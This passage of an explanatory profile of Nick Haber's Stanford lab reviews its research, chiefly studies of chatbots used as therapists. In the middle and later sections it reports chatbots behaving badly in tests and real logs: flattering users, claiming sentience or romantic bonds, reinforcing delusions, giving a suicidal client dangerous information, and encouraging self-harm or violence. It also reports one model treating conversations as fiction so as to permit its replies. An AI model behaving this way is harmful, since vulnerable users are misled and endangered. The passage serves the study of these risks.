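Cross and colleagues tested the agent in 30 scenarios across four games. It beat conventionally trained agents in three of the four games, although some of those had trained for more than a billion steps. Much of this advantage must come from what the LLM had already learned from human text, so the comparison with other LLM agents is a better test of the guessing method. The agent beat other LLM agents in most scenarios of every game.

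### Language models and education

By then language models had become central to the lab. The abstract of Haber's October 2023 talk, *Motivation, Representation, and Autonomous Agents*, starts with the "core motivations" humans are born with and ends with the opportunities language models offer for making systems more autonomous.

Eric Zelikman, a doctoral student in the lab, had already worked on STaR, a method that trains a language model on the chains of reasoning it generates that reach the right answer. STaR requires questions with known answers. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which Zelikman wrote with Haber, Goodman and others, removed that requirement by using ordinary text. The model generates a short hidden "thought" after every token (a word or piece of a word) and learns to produce thoughts that help it predict the text that follows. As with the curious agents, the training signal comes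 from prediction and doesn't require anyone to set a task.

Thinking after every token takes a lot of computation. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages until it no longer needs the hidden thoughts. Models that reason at length before answering are now common, but they generally do so once per answer rather than after every token, so Quiet-STaR is best read as an early experiment in that direction.

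The lab's work on education is more varied. In 2024, Haber, Karen Wang, Shima Salehi, the physicist Carl Wieman and Eric Burkholder published a study of ChatGPT's potential and pitfalls in solving science and engineering problems. Newer models have since replaced the ones available then, so the results don't show how well current chatbots would do. Another 2024 paper describes a search for patterns in how players of a puzzle game solve problems. Anya Ma, a doctoral student whom Haber advised with Jason Yeatman, set out to develop reading tests that adapt to each child.

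ML Anthology's page *Haber, Nick* lists eight machine learning papers from 2025, none with curiosity or play in the title. Several are about testing AI. *ResearchCodeBench* measures how well LLMs can turn new machine learning research into working code, and *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* looks for faulty questions in the tests. *When Models Know More than They Can Explain* concerns how much people learn from working with a model, which brings the lab back to education. The page lists no papers by Haber from 2026, though it may be out of date.

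*Is this machine playing?* (2026), a paper by other researchers, describes Eko, a language-model agent that nobody prompts to invent tasks, experiment or play. Its activity still sometimes resembled play and produced knowledge it could reuse. Unlike the 2018 agent, which started with no knowledge of the world, a language model was trained on many descriptions of people playing, so it is harder to tell whether Eko's play comes from something like curiosity or from imitation.

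## How Haber came to study chatbots used as therapists

Haber's research on chatbots as therapists began with a project by Jared Moore, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford who also works on social and moral reasoning. In an interview for The Thinking Mind Podcast's *Does ChatGPT Make a Good Therapist?*, Moore said the work began in spring 2024. People in Silicon Valley were saying that therapy is chatting and language models can chat, so language models could be therapists. Moore and some Stanford colleagues wanted to test that claim.

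Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) published their results a year later in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They credit the idea to Moore and Kevin Klyman, and credit Haber with methodology, editing, supervision and funding. They also thank a spring 2024 Stanford course on AI for feedback and ideas, which is consistent with the date Moore gives.

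Haber gave his reasons in *Chatbots as therapists?*, a 2025 episode of School's In, the Stanford education school's podcast. He said that people had started to use AI as a therapist, companies were selling products for this, and the team wanted to know what "good" would mean. When the host asked about the autism glasses, he said they had helped connect children with other people and were never meant as a companion, and he wondered how to do the same with LLMs. He did not say that the glasses had led him to the subject.

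It is plausible that this study grew out of the glasses and Haber's 2016 hope of measuring anxiety, by way of the lab's work on language models. But this is an inference, because neither Haber nor Moore describes the project's origin that way.

The seven authors came from several fields. Moore and William Agnew, a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, are computer scientists. Declan Grabb is a psychiatrist, Klyman works on AI policy, and Desmond Ong of the University of Texas at Austin is a psychologist. Stevie Chancellor of the University of Minnesota studies how people interact with computers, with a focus on mental health. Haber was the senior author, and the paper lists him and Ong as equal contributors.

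### What a therapist has to do

The paper is about LLMs that act as therapists with no human supervising them, in any setting where a client might be at risk or soon become so. The team first read ten documents used to train and guide therapists, so that they had a description of the job to judge the LLMs against. These included ethics codes from the American Psychological Association, treatment guidelines from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and therapy manuals. Two authors drafted a list of themes, and four then annotated the documents and settled their differences by discussion.

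They ended up with 17 features of good care. Many concern the conversation with the client, such as showing empathy, treating clients equally and challenging their thinking when appropriate. Others go beyond the conversation, such as setting homework, helping with housing or getting a client into hospital. Most of the manuals teach variants of cognitive behavioural therapy, so the list may represent other traditions poorly.

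The experiments covered only a few of these features. They tested whether models stigmatise people with mental health conditions and whether they respond properly to delusions, suicidal thinking and other acute symptoms. The team also turned the list into instructions and gave them to the models before each test to help them perform as well as possible.

### The stigma test

For the first experiment, the team adapted a survey that researchers had long used to measure stigma among the American public. The adapted survey used 72 short descriptions of fictional people who varied in gender, race and education. Each person had depression, alcohol dependence, schizophrenia or, as a control, ordinary daily troubles. The model then answered 14 multiple-choice questions about each person, such as whether it would be willing to work closely with them and whether they were likely to be violent.

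The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and four Meta models: Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. None of the models showed stigma towards people with daily troubles. All but the smallest showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Every model always answered against having the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

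That question is an odd one to ask a chatbot because a chatbot has no family. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model would treat a client. They also did not compare the models' answers with therapists' answers. The experiment therefore shows that the models treated some conditions worse than others, but not that they were more prejudiced than people.

Stanford's account of the study, *Exploring the dangers of AI in mental health care* (Wells, 2025), describes the stigma test as a test of therapy chatbots, but the team ran it only on the five general models. The team tested the commercial bots in the second experiment.

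### Replies to people in crisis

That experiment is more directly about safety. The team wrote ten messages from imagined clients, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thinking, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. Each message came with a yes-or-no question for judging the reply. In one message, the client is sure they are dead and cannot understand why other people are acting normally. An appropriate reply tells the client that they are probably alive. In one of the suicide-related messages, the client shares bad news and asks for information that could be dangerous in the circumstances. An appropriate reply withholds that information.

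The models received each message both on its own and at various points in transcripts of real therapy sessions. GPT-4o classified the replies. To check its classifications, a mental health practitioner and a computer scientist classified 100 replies themselves, and agreement was almost perfect.

GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. They responded well to mania almost every time and to suicidal thinking about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded well to delusions only about 45% of the time. None of the models told the client who claimed to be dead that this was untrue, though all invited the client to say more.

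The team also tested five publicly available chatbots: Pi, Serena, Noni, and two bots called "Therapist", one on OpenAI's GPT Store and one on Character.ai. The bots replied appropriately only about half the time. Noni, the only one from a dedicated therapy platform (7 Cups), did worst, at around 40%. It answered the client who claimed to be dead by mentioning "difficult feelings after passing away". Noni and the Character.ai bot also gave the dangerous information in the suicide-related test. Each bot answered only ten messages, so the ranking is not reliable.

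Moore and colleagues blame much of this on sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with and flatter the user. Therapists need to confront clients as well as support them, and a model trained to please users is poorly suited to telling someone that a belief is false. Larger models did no better overall, so the team doubted that scale alone would solve the problem.

According to the paper, better instructions improved the models' replies dramatically, although Haber told School's In that the team's attempts to instruct the models "didn't help at all". The paper is the better source, but he may have meant that the models still fell short, which is true. He also expected more intensive methods, such as further training on examples, to help more.

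The therapists passed the same test, so the standard was not too strict. But ten scripted messages are a small sample of what clients say, and inserting them into real transcripts produced some abrupt changes of subject. No patients took part, so the study measured unsafe replies rather than harm to patients. The models tested are also out of date. In September 2025, Moore told The Thinking Mind Podcast that GPT-5 already did better than GPT-4o on the test messages, but gave no figures. Two months later, Haber warned listeners that AI was changing quickly and their results might differ.

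### Haber's position

The paper concludes that LLMs should not replace therapists. Some of its reasons are practical problems that a better model might not have. Others are meant to apply to any LLM. The paper argues that therapy depends on a relationship between people, and that an LLM has no identity and no stake in a relationship. The experiments don't test this argument.

Haber himself put more weight on what LLMs might do well. He told Wells that some people see real benefits from using LLMs as companions, confidants and therapists, but that the study had found "significant risks". He said LLMs might have "a really powerful future in therapy" but that people need to think critically about exactly what their role should be, and he did not want people to reduce the message to "LLMs for therapy is bad". He suggested that LLMs could help patients with lower-stakes tasks such as journaling,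 reflection or coaching. The paper also suggests uses that support human care, such as playing a patient for trainee therapists or helping people find a therapist and claim on their insurance.

On School's In, one of the hosts described a service for schools in which students talk to a chatbot while a psychiatrist monitors the conversations. Haber said this kind of hybrid made a lot of sense to him. He also thought that having less at stake with a machine could make it easier for reluctant people to start therapy. He worried that some tools would set people on "a trajectory of isolation".

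### The Therabot trial

The best evidence that a chatbot can treat people comes from Therabot, a Dartmouth College chatbot that the psychiatrist Michael Heinz and the clinical psychologist Nicholas Jacobson began developing in 2019. It was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Psychiatric News (2025) reported that its developers trained it on simulated therapy conversations written by a team that included a psychiatrist and a psychologist.

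In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the rest on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that users' symptoms fell by 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about body image and weight. Users also improved more than people on the waiting list, which is stronger evidence for Therabot because some users would have improved without it. The trial cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, or better than some other form of regular attention.

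Moore and colleagues write in their paper that three features of the trial "challenge the robustness" of its findings. The trial's researchers excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model checked whether users were in crisis, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent and corrected unsafe ones. The criticism is partly unfair, because these are sensible precautions for a first trial, but they do mean that the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised chatbots or people in acute danger. Moore later sounded more favourable, telling WNYC's *The Future of Using AI for Therapy* that the study "was a good one" and that purpose-built tools differ greatly from general chatbots.

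The two studies mostly do not conflict. The Dartmouth trial tested a specialised chatbot under supervision on people who were not in crisis, while Moore's team tested general models and commercial bots on the crises that the trial had excluded. Heinz himself told Dartmouth that no generative AI agent was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health. The trial is evidence against any claim that talking to a machine cannot help, but Moore's team does not claim this, and accepts in the 2025 paper that LLMs can reduce some clients' depressive symptoms.

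A harder objection to the paper is that many people have no therapist to replace. According to the paper, only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For the rest, the relevant comparison is between a chatbot and no care, which the study did not test. The paper argues that the stakes are too high and that low-quality bots can do harm. This is a reason for caution, but it does not show how the harms compare with the benefits.

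### Delusional spirals

In the 2025 study, the models had the most trouble with delusions. The group next studied real users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs and a chatbot's replies reinforce each other. Haber is an author, and this time the paper credits him with helping to conceive the study and draft the text, as well as with supervision and funding.

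The team recruited people through a survey and the Human Line Project, a support organisation. They defined 28 kinds of message and used an LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, to search the logs for them. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%.

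Conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest as they did otherwise. Such messages might keep people talking, or the most absorbed users might both talk longest and become romantic. The data cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to people in danger. The logs contained 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. One of the 19 participants died by suicide. After users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. (The paper's text gives 17% for encouragement at one point, apparently because the two figures were mixed up.)

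Because the team chose people who had come to harm, the study cannot show how common such spirals are or that chatbots cause them. The automatic labelling was also rough, matching the majority of human raters on 77.9% of a sample of 560 messages. Two authors checked all 133 messages the LLM had labelled as violent and rejected 51. They corrected only the figures for suicidal and violent thoughts in this way.

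In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used chat logs to study whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's false beliefs. They built a statistical model in which influence builds up over a conversation but also decays. Haber is again an author, along with the Stanford psychologist Carol Dweck.

### Tests on newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which Haber co-wrote, is the closest thing to a retest of the 2025 findings on 2026 models, but it uses these logs instead of the original ten messages. The team took 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users. They gave a new model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. Another LLM, GPT-5.1, checked the reply for 16 behaviours linked to delusional spirals. The team then moved on to the user's next real message, so the new model's replies never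 changed the course of the conversation.

The table shows how often three kinds of behaviour occurred:

| Source of the replies | Delusional content | Claims of a bond with the user | Help with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

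Comparing the new models with the first row makes them all look better than they are. The team picked these passages because the original replies were bad, so almost any new set of replies would contain fewer problems. Even GPT-4o, which wrote most of the originals, did much better when the team ran it again. The second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with it, GPT-5.4 is a real improvement, while Grok 4.20 is worse than a much older model.

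Progress was uneven in other ways. GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm or violence in 63.2% of the relevant cases, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations, but the small model Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 5.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 claimed a bond with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason longer before replying made no clear difference. In its reasoning, one large Qwen model often classified a conversation as fiction or role play, and therefore as permissible.

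The chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. When the team added 350 earlier messages to the history, the failure rate after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Safety tests that use only short exchanges will therefore miss some of these failures.

The results come from only 18 people's conversations, and the tests left out the memory features of commercial chatbots. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work, and an OpenAI model did the judging, which could conceivably have favoured OpenAI's own models. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score does not show that a model is clinically safe. Newer models have come out since these tests.

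### Regulation and wider risks

Haber has co-authored several policy proposals, always as one of many authors. The 2025 paper calls for "precautionary restrictions" on LLMs as therapists. The chat-log study recommends that general-purpose chatbots not claim to be sentient or express romantic or platonic attachment to users, and that companies share anonymised records of harm with researchers.

The group's website, SPIRALS, lists two documents specifically about regulation. One is a response to the FDA on medical devices that use AI, and the other is about chatbots used for therapy and emotional support. Haber is not an author of either. Moore told The Thinking Mind Podcast that bans on AI therapy bots might be justified, depending on how lawmakers framed them, but that better ways to evaluate the models were more necessary. Haber has not endorsed or rejected a ban in his interviews about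 this work.

Haber told School's In that society was running a "grand experiment" by releasing powerful AI tools whose behaviour nobody entirely understands. He said academics should pay close attention to which groups are at risk and to what leads people into isolation or down "rabbit holes". He advised parents and teachers to explain to children that chatbots tend to agree with them and can go wrong over long conversations. He thought access could be limited, but said the technology was not going away.

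He made a similar point about the chat logs in Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026). He said that when people put chatbots designed as helpful assistants to all sorts of uses, "consequences emerge", and that delusional spirals are a particularly acute one. He hoped that understanding them might prevent harm.

All of these remarks concern harm to the people who use chatbots. Moore has also discussed the possibility of AI systems taking over, and considers it less likely than nearer-term harms. Haber did not address that question in these interviews.
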